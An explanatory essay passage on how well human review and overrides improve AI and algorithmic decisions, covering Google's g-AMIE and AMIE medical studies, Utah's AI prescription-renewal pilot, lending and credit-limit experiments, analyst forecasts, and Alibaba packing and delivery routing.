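Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, takes over more of the consultation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It questions the patient by text but may not give individual advice, such as a likely diagnosis or recommended tests, medicines or lifestyle changes. A second AI agent screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that break this rule. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the symptoms could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

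After the conversation, a third agent writes a medical note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reviews all this later on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the conversation, the note and the message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, and the patient gets no diagnosis if the doctor does neither.

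The test used 60 invented cases played by actors. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care doctors and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same ban on advice. Another 20 doctors, with more experience, reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Independent doctors then rated the notes both before and after the reviewers' edits, and an AI graded the diagnoses against the known answers.

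| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Warning signs covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Main diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved a message to the patient | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

The AI's lapses were minor, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The comparison is hard on the doctors, though, because doctors normally explain what they think is wrong as they go, and these doctors had no training in holding it back.

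The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to change the AI's draft message in 45% of cases and its plan in half. But their edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13, which fails the test of Human Correction by a wide margin. The independent doctors also thought that 43% of the messages had not been edited appropriately.

In the rest of the plan, edits tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests. The reviewers were consistently good at correcting details that the AI had made up, probably because they could compare the note with the conversation beside it. They had nothing similar to check a diagnosis against, and in this study the AI was better at diagnosis than many doctors.

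This may underestimate what a reviewing doctor can do. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not question the patient. Some edits added safety warnings or shortened the text, and other doctors might reasonably value those changes differently. Still, unlike the Penda studies, this study compared the AI's drafts with and without human review, and it found no reliable gain from the review. The clearest benefit was that reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

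### AMIE with real patients

Google and a Boston hospital have since tried a less restricted AMIE on 100 real patients who had booked urgent appointments (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE interviewed each patient up to five days before the visit and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A second doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk.

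The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. They spoke up three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as still to come. This is encouraging, but clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Live supervision also occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, so a clinic could hardly sustain it as a permanent safeguard.

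Each patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to read either. A system that waits for approval, like g-AMIE, prevents doctors from skipping the review entirely, though it can't ensure that they read carefully.

The study also compared the doctors' treatment plans with AMIE's. Raters who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. Most of the doctors had probably seen AMIE's suggested diagnoses, though not its plans. They presumably knew more than AMIE about what their clinic could offer and what a patient would do.

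### An AI that decides

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced a pilot in which the health company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The agreement runs for 12 months. It began in October 2025, according to the AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*.

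The AI can renew only medicines that a patient already takes, for 30 to 90 days. Medical Economics (2026) lists high blood pressure, diabetes and thyroid disease among the conditions covered. Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026) reports that the AI can renew 190 medicines, but not controlled substances, ADHD treatments, pain medicines or injections.

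The patient goes online and answers questions like those a doctor would ask. If the AI decides that a renewal is appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy for $4. If it detects a clinical concern, it passes the case to a clinician. As with other forms of deferral, a concern that the AI fails to detect never reaches a person.

Doctors also check some of the approvals. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can prescribe alone in that class. After that, a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions goes to safety review.

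A check of 250 cases is likely to find common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI wrongly approved one renewal in 100, doctors who recognised every error would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If it wrongly approved one in 1,000, the chance would fall to 22%, though that rate would still mean 100 wrong approvals in every 100,000 renewals. The later sample would include about one in ten of the faulty renewals, so it could reveal a pattern but would not protect the patients whose faulty renewals were not sampled.

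The doctors can also miss an error if they and the AI lack the same information. For instance, a patient may not know that a recent blood test calls for a lower dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider, and compares this with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because a busy doctor may also approve a renewal without looking at much. Delays also do harm if patients run out of medicine while they wait. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) presents the programme as a response to severe shortages of clinicians.

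Utah's medical board wanted the state's AI prescription pilot halted by July, Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

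A patient harmed by a renewal can still seek compensation from Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to protect the state offices involved from any claims. Its list of Doctronic's obligations includes having enough money to run the system responsibly but does not mention insurance.

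When the pilot was announced, Doctronic claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported. That figure covers treatment plans in general, so it doesn't show how safe the renewals are. Even for renewals, high agreement would be easy to reach if doctors approved nearly every request. A more useful measure is how often a doctor would have refused a renewal that the AI approved.

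The draft agreement does require Doctronic to collect something close to this. Each month, the company must tell the state how many approvals and refusals physicians reviewed, and how often they agreed with each type of decision. It must also report any harm it learns of. The agreement rates for approvals would show how often the human check finds a problem, but they could be too high if reviewers see the AI's decision first and tend to go along with it. Having doctors decide a random sample of requests before they see the AI's answer would be a better test.

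## Lending and share-price forecasts: people who adjust a model's output

Utah's draft agreement would show how often doctors disagree with an AI's prescription decisions, but a disagreement alone doesn't show who was right. Lenders eventually find out whether a borrower repaid, which makes lending a good place to measure what people add when they adjust a model's output. A major limitation is that lenders rarely find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

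### From application to decision

About 90% of American car loans come through a dealer. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes how these loans work. The dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders electronically. Each lender gets a credit report from one of three national bureaus, usually with a FICO score, a standard rating of how likely someone is to repay. The lender also runs the data through its own scoring model. It then uses the risk and the terms of the deal to put the applicant in a tier, which determines the price.

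A threshold turns a score into a decision. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that goes bad. If d is the probability of default, the loan is worth making when

1,000 × (1 − d) > 4,000 × d

This is true when d is below 20%. If the lender charged enough interest to earn $2,000 on a good loan, the threshold would rise to 33%, so a legal cap on interest rates can force a lender to turn riskier people away. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of a bank whose online platform automatically approves loans when the estimated chance of repayment is high enough. Most of these loans are for less than $1,000, which would hardly pay for a loan officer's time.

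With larger loans, an officer can correct the data, overturn the approval or rejection, or approve the loan but change the amount, interest rate or length. Banks that lend to businesses often let managers alter the score. A manager may do this because of something in the firm's accounts, or because of what economists call soft information, such as an impression of the owner's honesty, which is hard to put into a form that a model can use. A lender would expect to find broken-leg cases in soft information. If the officer always accepts the model's answer, the score in effect determines the outcome, which is what concerned the EU's Court of Justice about credit scores.

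### A slider for business credit

A company that supplies goods and lets the buyer pay later is also a lender. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) describes an experiment with 428 such suppliers. All of them used a credit-scoring service called Credit2B. Its neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late and scored the customer from 0 to 100. Credit2B then used the score to recommend a credit limit. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, too many to assess one by one.

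On November 30, 2018, Credit2B gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider on each customer's page. It started at the recommended limit, and the supplier could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other suppliers saw only a fixed number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers without the slider could still lend more or less than the recommended limit, but some needed a senior manager's approval. Many companies also required a Credit2B report for each loan, and moving the slider changed the limit printed in the report. In effect, the slider made it easier to get a different limit through the company's controls.

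Before the experiment, suppliers in both groups lent amounts that differed from the recommended limits by about 51% on average. This gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer large increases, which moved credit towards customers with lower scores, but they didn't lend measurably more in total.

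Over the next two months, late payment fell more among suppliers with the slider, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of customer:

| Customers | Late payment with the slider, compared with suppliers without it |
|---|---|
| All | 13% lower |
| Private firms with no social media accounts | 18% lower |
| Private firms with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | No clear difference |
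| Firms that many suppliers compete for | 25% higher, though this could be chance |

The slider helped most with firms about which the model had little information. Some suppliers kept notes on their customers, which give some idea of what the suppliers knew. One note reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Another quotes an email from a struggling firm that promised to pay because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start. Suppliers wrote notes about 18% of the customers with the largest deviations and 6% of the rest.

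Orders also grew 68% more among suppliers with the slider, so they may have accepted slower payers to win sales. That could explain the result for firms that many suppliers compete for, which looks like bad judgement if the only aim is to avoid late payment. The model predicted only late payment, and a person can reasonably override it for the sake of something it doesn't measure. However, the 68% estimate is very imprecise, as the published standard error is compatible with anything from an extra 4% to more than a tripling.

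Sutherland (2020) questions whether the suppliers were using private knowledge, because the slider increased deviations most for newer customers, whom they had less time to get to know. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers investigate new customers thoroughly, and that the model has few past payments to judge them by. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either.

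The experiment has other weaknesses. Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from how much each customer owed. They also chose which kinds of customer to compare without publishing a plan in advance, and Costello was on Credit2B's advisory board. The main problem for assessing synergy is that suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations. The experiment therefore compares suppliers who had more freedom with suppliers who had less, and has no group in which the model decided alone.

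### Car loans: underwriters against an algorithm

In 2013, a large American car lender launched an automated system that decided loan applications on its own. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about two million applications that the lender had randomly divided between this system and its human underwriters. About 140,000 of them became loans.

The underwriters' loans made a profit of 26.4%. The algorithm's loans made 2.7 percentage points more and were 6.8% less likely to default. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more rather than from judging them better.

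The underwriters' pay probably explains part of the difference. In *Rise of the Machines*, a set of comments on the study, Indarte (2021) notes that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Lenders compete for each car loan, so an underwriter could win more contracts by offering better terms.

This temptation was strongest for loans of just under 125% of the car's value, because the lender's rules required a higher interest rate above that line. Human underwriters made unusually many loans just below it, to riskier borrowers and at lower rates than the algorithm charged. After three years, the algorithm's loans just below the line had a default rate eight percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

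The later journal version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, even though judgement seems to matter most for complicated applications. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate. If they are, this result may again reflect pay as much as ability.

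These results are compatible with those of the slider experiment. Suppliers trade with their customers regularly and learn things about them that aren't in any credit file, whereas a car underwriter usually handles an application from a stranger, sent by a dealer who wants to sell a car. The car lender also assigned each application to either an underwriter or the algorithm, so its experiment measured how well each did alone, which the slider experiment didn't, but not how well they did together.

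The algorithm's advantage may also depend on the economy staying much as it was when the lender collected the training data. Khoei tested this with American car loans from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders automate far more decisions once an applicant's credit score passes a cutoff. Borrowers just above and just below that cutoff are very similar, so comparing them shows the effect of automation.

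Before the pandemic, automation made no clear difference to defaults near these points. Afterwards, defaults on automated loans rose compared with defaults on loans that people approved. Human underwriters responded to the crisis by making smaller and shorter loans. Khoei suggests that they also anticipated layoffs and trusted credit scores less, which were higher than they should have been because many borrowers had temporary permission to skip payments. Interest rates on automated loans also rose, which may have caused some of the extra defaults by making the loans harder to repay.

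Khoei also compared whole lenders. At those that had automated everything, the extra defaults came mainly from people with low incomes, low credit scores and large loans relative to the car's value. In the earlier experiment, the algorithm's advantage over people was largest for risky borrowers. A lender that used that result in normal times to decide who should handle risky applications would have chosen the algorithm, and then had more defaults in 2020.

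Lenders that used both methods gave only slightly more applications to people during the pandemic, because they had too few underwriters and couldn't hire quickly. Keeping experienced underwriters is therefore partly insurance. It may look like a waste of money in a normal year, and nobody has shown how many it is worth keeping.

### The borrowers nobody sees

Almost everything lenders know about repayment comes from people they chose to lend to. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail decisions. If a judge keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have turned up in court.

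This affects how a lender judges overrides. In a made-up example, a model and a loan officer consider 200 applicants, and the officer has the final say. As before, a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $4,000.

| Model | Officer | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Does the lender find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 80 | 72 | 8 | Yes |
| Approve | Reject | 20 | 17 | 3 | No |
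| Reject | Approve | 10 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Reject | Reject | 90 | 54 | 36 | No |

The officer approved ten people whom the model would have rejected. Seven of them repaid, but the three defaults cost more than those seven loans earned, so the lender's accounts show a loss of $5,000. The officer also rejected 20 people whom the model would have approved. Lending to them would have earned $5,000, so these rejections cost the lender just as much, but its accounts don't show the missed profit.

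The rejections also lower the officer's default rate. Of the 100 people the model approved, 11 would have defaulted. The officer rejected 20 of them, which left eight defaults in 80 loans, or 10%. A colleague who accepted all 100 would have a default rate of 11% but would earn the lender $45,000 instead of $40,000. A bank that judged its staff by default rates would reward the officer, who earned it less, and would encourage both of them to reject more people.

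A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. At best, it learns that the person borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but that was a different loan on different terms. Breast screening has a milder version of this problem, because a cancer that arbitrators wrongly dismiss is usually found within a few years.

A lender can be missing repayment outcomes for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the American online lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans in 2012 whose outcomes are now known. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of them, or 16%. LendingClub also rejected 337,277 applications that year. If all the rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would have been 2%, and if none would have, it would have been 89%. The true rate is somewhere between the two, but repayment records alone aren't enough to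 determine it.

The gap also makes it hard to tell whether a lender is fair. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes data from another lender, where people from disadvantaged regions made 21.7% of the applications but received only 19.7% of the loans. The lender may have been too strict with them, or they may have been riskier on average. To tell which, the researchers needed to know how the rejected applicants would have repaid, and they had to simulate that.

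Overrides can also bias the next model. Suppose the officer in the example approves ten applicants with poor records because of something they said in person. If the bank then trains a new model on its approved loans, the model will underestimate the risk of lending to people with poor records, because the data include only those who impressed the officer.

The most direct solution is to lend to everyone for a while. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes an experiment in which an online lending platform approved every application for three weeks. It normally approved about 37% of first applications. Few banks would be willing to do this with large loans, and lending to people who can't repay may also harm the borrowers.

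A bank that only wants to check its officers' overrides could spend much less by approving a random sample of the applicants whom the model accepts and an officer rejects. In the example, loans to these applicants would earn an average of $250 each, while loans to applicants whom both rejected would lose $1,000 each. The bank would have to follow the model over the officer in the sampled cases, which officers might resent, but it would learn whether their caution saves money.

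### Loan officers with the last word

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a small-business lender in China that has tried three ways of deciding on loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that loan officers decided every case until 2020, and an AI then decided alone until mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates at 24%, the company could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It also faced stronger competition and wanted to reach a wider range of businesses, so it brought people back.

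The AI now analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer and the employee who handled the application talk to the applicant online for about half an hour, and the officer makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

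| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Average length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

On average, the officers added 0.209% of the amount borrowed to the lender's profit, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. Their largest losses were bigger than their largest gains. Even with the most extreme results trimmed, their effect on profit ranged from a loss of 24% of the amount borrowed to a gain of 11%.

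Nobody lent on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues estimated the profit those terms would have earned. They assumed that borrowers would have defaulted equally often and would have borrowed less in proportion to the AI's lower limit. The officers' advantage comes mainly from lending more. Their limits were 27% higher than the AI's but their profits were only 9% higher, so they earned less per yuan lent. If the company could have lent the difference to similar customers on the AI's terms, it would probably have done better by following the AI. But many borrowers might have refused the AI's higher rates, in which case the estimate overstates the AI's profits. The officers' average gain is small enough that an error in the assumption about either defaults or borrowing could reverse it.

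The differences between loans are more informative, because errors in these assumptions are less likely to explain them. Chen and colleagues compared the officers' contribution under various conditions:

| Condition | Change in the officer's contribution, as a share of the amount borrowed |
|---|---|
| Officer recorded soft information, such as family support or a referral from an existing client | 0.2 to 0.5 points higher |
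| Officer had a reason to be lenient or was poorly placed to check the application | 0.6 to 1.0 points lower |
| Officer probably distrusted the AI or was tired | 0.2 to 1.5 points lower |

An officer's reasons to be lenient included coming from the same town as the borrower and having approved fewer loans than colleagues. The researchers treated busy hours and the days around national holidays as signs of tiredness. Distrust is harder to measure. One sign they used was an officer asking for financial data that the AI had already processed, but an officer might also do that because something about the applicant seemed wrong.

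Even so, a single bad condition could wipe out several times the average gain. This suggests the lender would benefit more from deciding when officers may change the AI's terms than from debating whether to employ them. For example, it could stop assigning officers to applicants from their home town.

In July 2024 the company began to include loan quality in its evaluations of officers. Soft information then became more valuable and reasons to be lenient did less harm, but distrust and tiredness did more harm. Perhaps officers felt they had to second-guess the AI more often now that they were responsible for bad loans, although the study can't confirm this.

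Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their results, because the company told them that officers rarely reject anyone whom the AI approves. If so, there are few hidden overrides like those in the earlier example, but no one can check this without the records.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found clearer evidence of synergy. In their field experiment, evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions on loan applications together than either made alone. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the reasons for the algorithm's recommendation.

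In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of overrides. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Seeing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it helped them choose the right cases to override. The most useful sign was a recommendation that didn't fit the reasons given for it, such as a rejection that listed a steady income and a clean repayment record as the main factors.

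A contradiction gives the evaluator a specific reason to doubt a particular recommendation, so it is easier to use than the bare probability that the radiologists saw in the X-ray experiment.

Lu also says that the joint decisions turned away fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. That would benefit applicants. Ordinary lending records can't show this effect, so the claim is only as reliable as the experiment's information on how rejected applicants would have repaid.

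Neither study tested an AI agent based on a language model. The Chinese lender's system uses older machine-learning methods, and the officers' advantage comes from talking to applicants and writing notes about the conversation. A language model can read such notes and could probably conduct much of the interview. If so, the officers might add less than they did in 2024, unless applicants reveal more to a person or find a person harder to mislead. A lender could test this by having an AI interview a random share of applicants before an officer meets them.

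### Share-price forecasts

Investment analysts predict companies' share prices, and their predictions can later be checked against the actual prices. Selective labels are much less of a problem here than in lending, because a share has a price whether or not anyone recommended buying it.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" by training machine-learning models on company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. A second version also used human analysts' forecasts. The analysts never saw the AI's prediction and could not adjust the final one. A model learned how much weight to give their forecasts, much as Steyvers and colleagues' model did with people's answers about distorted photographs.

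The AI alone beat most of the analysts' forecasts. With their forecasts added, it beat 57.8% of the forecasts and outperformed the AI-only version in most years, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). An investor couldn't have known in advance which forecasts would be among the roughly 42% that beat the combined model.

The combination was especially good at avoiding very large errors. Maryland Smith (2024), the business school where Cao works, reports that the combination avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. The Chinese loan officers, by contrast, sometimes made decisions far worse than the AI's recommendation, possibly because they made the final decision and nothing limited the damage when they were badly wrong. A model that gives each analyst's forecast a limited weight can benefit from the analyst's knowledge while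 reducing the effect of mistakes.

The AI did best when there was a lot of information and companies had disclosed it clearly. Analysts did better when a forecast depended on knowing how an institution or industry worked. Chen and colleagues, summarising the results, list the kinds of company for which analysts' forecasts added most:

- companies whose shares people rarely trade
- companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands
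- companies with volatile earnings
- companies in financial distress

Past data are a poor guide to many of these companies. A drug company's value may depend on one patent, and a company close to bankruptcy may survive only if its creditors agree to wait. The slider helped suppliers in the same circumstances, and their knowledge was most useful for firms that published little about themselves.

The AI's lead over analysts shrank with time. Cao and colleagues attribute this to analysts gaining access to AI tools and to "alternative data", information from less conventional sources such as satellite images of shop car parks. In the 2024 version, once such data became available, analysts caught up only if their employers had also invested in AI. The later human forecasts therefore relied partly on AI, so the study can't show whether unaided analysts had improved.

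The study was first drafted in March 2021, so its results predate language models that can process company reports, news and industry research, which covers some of what made analysts useful. Chen and colleagues cite research on Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, which found that analysts had made language models part of their work and that this influenced their forecasts. A new version of the study would have to compare AI with analysts who already use AI, and their mistakes would probably overlap more than before. The formula for shared errors implies that each could then correct fewer of the other's mistakes.

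### Advice with a banker's name on it

A person can also change what customers do with an AI's advice without improving it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers a new investment in personal loans. An AI produced advice on which loans to fund. Bankers saw this advice and made the final decisions on a second version. They changed the kind of advice considerably, but its average quality stayed about the same.

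The researchers approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer first decided unaided, then received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to receive the AI's advice, the bankers' version, or the bankers' version without being told that an AI had contributed.

Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had helped produce it, particularly for risky investments. The advice was good, so following it more closely left them better off. Knowing about the AI's part made no significant difference. In a further online experiment, having a person involved made people feel more comfortable with the advice, but there was no evidence that they expected the banker to improve it.

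The bankers added nothing by the definition of synergy, since their advice was no better than the AI's, but they gave customers comfort, which mattered to them. That comfort would also make people more willing to follow bad advice. A bank that kept a banker in the process mainly to reassure customers would have little reason to check whether the banker ever caught a mistake.

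## Packing and delivery routes: plans that expect workers to deviate

Some warehouses and delivery companies deliberately learn from workers' overrides, whereas a lender that trains a new model on the loans its officers approved does so by accident. These companies find where workers have departed from a computed plan, predict where it will happen again, and change the plan in advance. This can pass one worker's knowledge on to everyone else, but it can also spread bad habits, because a record of what workers did rarely shows why they did it.

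### Larger boxes at Alibaba

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm chooses the box for each order and the sequence in which packers should put the items in, so as to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for about 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box. The larger box uses more cardboard, and switching takes longer, presumably because the packer has often already tried the first box and has to fetch another.

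The researchers distinguish two causes of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and a better solution. For example, an item might be bulkier than the algorithm's records suggest, which would be a small broken-leg case. In a complexity deviation, the plan would work, but the packer can't or won't carry it out exactly. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) mentions orders with many items or unusual shapes, which are hard to arrange as instructed.

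The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict which orders packers were likely to move to a larger box. A new version of the algorithm recommended a larger box for those orders from the start. Packers could still choose a different one.

Alibaba tested the change from August 27 to September 9, 2018, on 782,360 packages and 757 workers. It randomly assigned each order to the original algorithm or the new one. Because it randomised orders rather than workers, a few unusually fast packers were unlikely to distort the result. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that, among the orders the model had picked out, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

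Fewer switches alone would prove little, since any company can reduce overrides by recommending what workers would have done anyway. The time saved is better evidence. Avoided switches probably don't account for all of it, because the change prevented a switch in only about six of every 100 of these orders, and each would have had to save around four fifths of the time an average order takes. The larger box probably also made packing quicker for people who would have managed with the smaller one.

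Most of them would have managed. With the original algorithm, packers moved fewer than a third of these orders to a larger box, so the new algorithm often used extra cardboard to prevent a switch that wasn't going to happen. A made-up example shows why this can still be worthwhile. Suppose an order takes 60 seconds to pack in either box, but 100 seconds if the packer starts with the small one and switches. The larger box costs extra cardboard worth 10 seconds of the packer's time. If p is the chance of a switch, recommending the larger box is cheaper when

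60 × (1 − p) + 110 × p > 70

This is true when p is above 20%. The larger box is the better recommendation for a packer who may not follow the plan, even though the small one would be better if the packer were sure to follow it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) develops this idea for recommendations in general.

The experiment measured whether the new recommendation saved time, so it didn't need to establish why a particular packer would have switched to a larger box. But the right remedy depends on the reason. If the algorithm has the wrong measurements for a product, correcting them would fix the plan for every order that includes that product. If packers dislike fiddly arrangements, the larger box accommodates that preference, and its value depends on the price of cardboard. Miller reports that the time savings outweigh the extra cost of boxes and that Alibaba could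 save over $2.6 million a year. These estimates may not account for the packaging's environmental impact.

Two weeks is also too short to show what happens if the system keeps learning. Even with the new recommendations, packers switched to a larger box in 23.8% of the selected orders. A model retrained on those switches might recommend larger boxes again, and packers might get used to the extra room. Alibaba could check for this by continuing to give a random share of orders the original recommendation.

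### Why drivers leave the route

Delivery companies use software that takes the travel time between every pair of stops and looks for the order that takes the least time overall, which mathematicians call the travelling salesman problem. Drivers often choose a different order. Li and Phillips (2018) studied a year of deliveries by a soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States and found that 75% of them did not follow the planned order, according to *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025).

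These departures are fairly predictable. Li and Phillips could predict whether a driver would deviate with 71% accuracy in Mexico and 84% in the United States, and customers' postcodes were among the most useful predictors. Drivers were more likely to deviate, and to make the route longer, when they had more customers to visit.

Workers sometimes have good reasons to deviate. *Predicting drivers' route trajectories in last-mile delivery* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points to what drivers know about roads, kerbs and when customers are available. A driver may know where a van can stop, or avoid a street with a school on it in the morning. A plan that minimises travel time would not account for either unless someone had added them to its data.

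### Amazon's drivers as teachers

In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a competition to build this kind of knowledge into software. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model. The teams received 6,112 routes that Amazon's drivers had driven. According to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), Amazon had graded 2,718 of them as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. The grades reflected practical matters such as productivity and customer satisfaction.

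The teams had to sequence new sets of stops to closely match the high-quality routes of experienced drivers, rather than find the quickest route. The planner would then incorporate some of the drivers' judgement, although it is debatable whose judgement the result would reflect.

Drivers tended to group their stops by zone, even when a route that ignored the zones would have been quicker on paper. The method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* was to extract such patterns from past routes and make the computed routes obey them. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) took another approach. Ordinary route planning starts with the cost of each trip between stops and finds the cheapest route. Inverse optimisation starts with the driver's route and looks for costs that would make it the cheapest:

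cost of the driver's route ≤ cost of any other route

The program adjusts the costs until this holds as nearly as possible for all the routes in the data. Suppose drivers in zone A regularly go to zone C before zone B, although B is closer. The program may then set the cost of going from A to B higher than the map suggests. The higher cost improves the plan if B has nowhere to park at that hour. But the program will also raise the cost if the drivers just like to have lunch in C, because it is designed on the assumption that drivers have good reasons for their routes.

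Amazon's grades offer some protection against this because they reflect how well a route worked, not just how often drivers chose it. But each grade covers a whole route, so a good route can still include a bad habit. The data also include very few poor routes, under 2% of the total.

*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the competition for leaving out the total cost of a route. In one example, the driver's route took 177 minutes of travel, and a similar one that still grouped stops by zone would have taken 174.5. The saving is small, but the competition rewarded similarity to the drivers' routes, so teams had no reason to look for it. The scoring also could not show whether drivers would have followed the proposed routes, or finished sooner if they had.

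*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) presents a more recent method that makes it easier for people to check what the planner has learned. The method learns both readable rules and costs between zones from the Amazon data, and it predicted new routes better than models that learned only costs. A manager can read a rule and ask drivers why they follow it, which is much harder with thousands of adjusted costs.

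### Couriers in Shanghai

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied whether deviating saves time, using records of 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai by Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm. Their main analysis covers 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops. They didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they computed the quickest routes themselves, using travel times predicted from past deliveries. A "deviation" is a departure from these computed routes, which the couriers never saw.

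The couriers' next stop matched the computed one 47% of the time. The rate was 65% when they had two parcels left and below 30% when they had 14 or more. They strongly preferred nearby stops, even when going there first made the rest of the route longer. The next table compares the predicted time for the couriers' routes with that for the computed ones:

| Routes | Median extra time | Share at least as quick as the computed route |
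|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 6.2% |
| Shorter routes | 29% | 11.5% |
| Longer routes | 80% | 0.2% |
| Couriers with more than 11 days' work | 54% | 6.2% |
| Couriers with 11 days' work or less | 55% | 6.5% |

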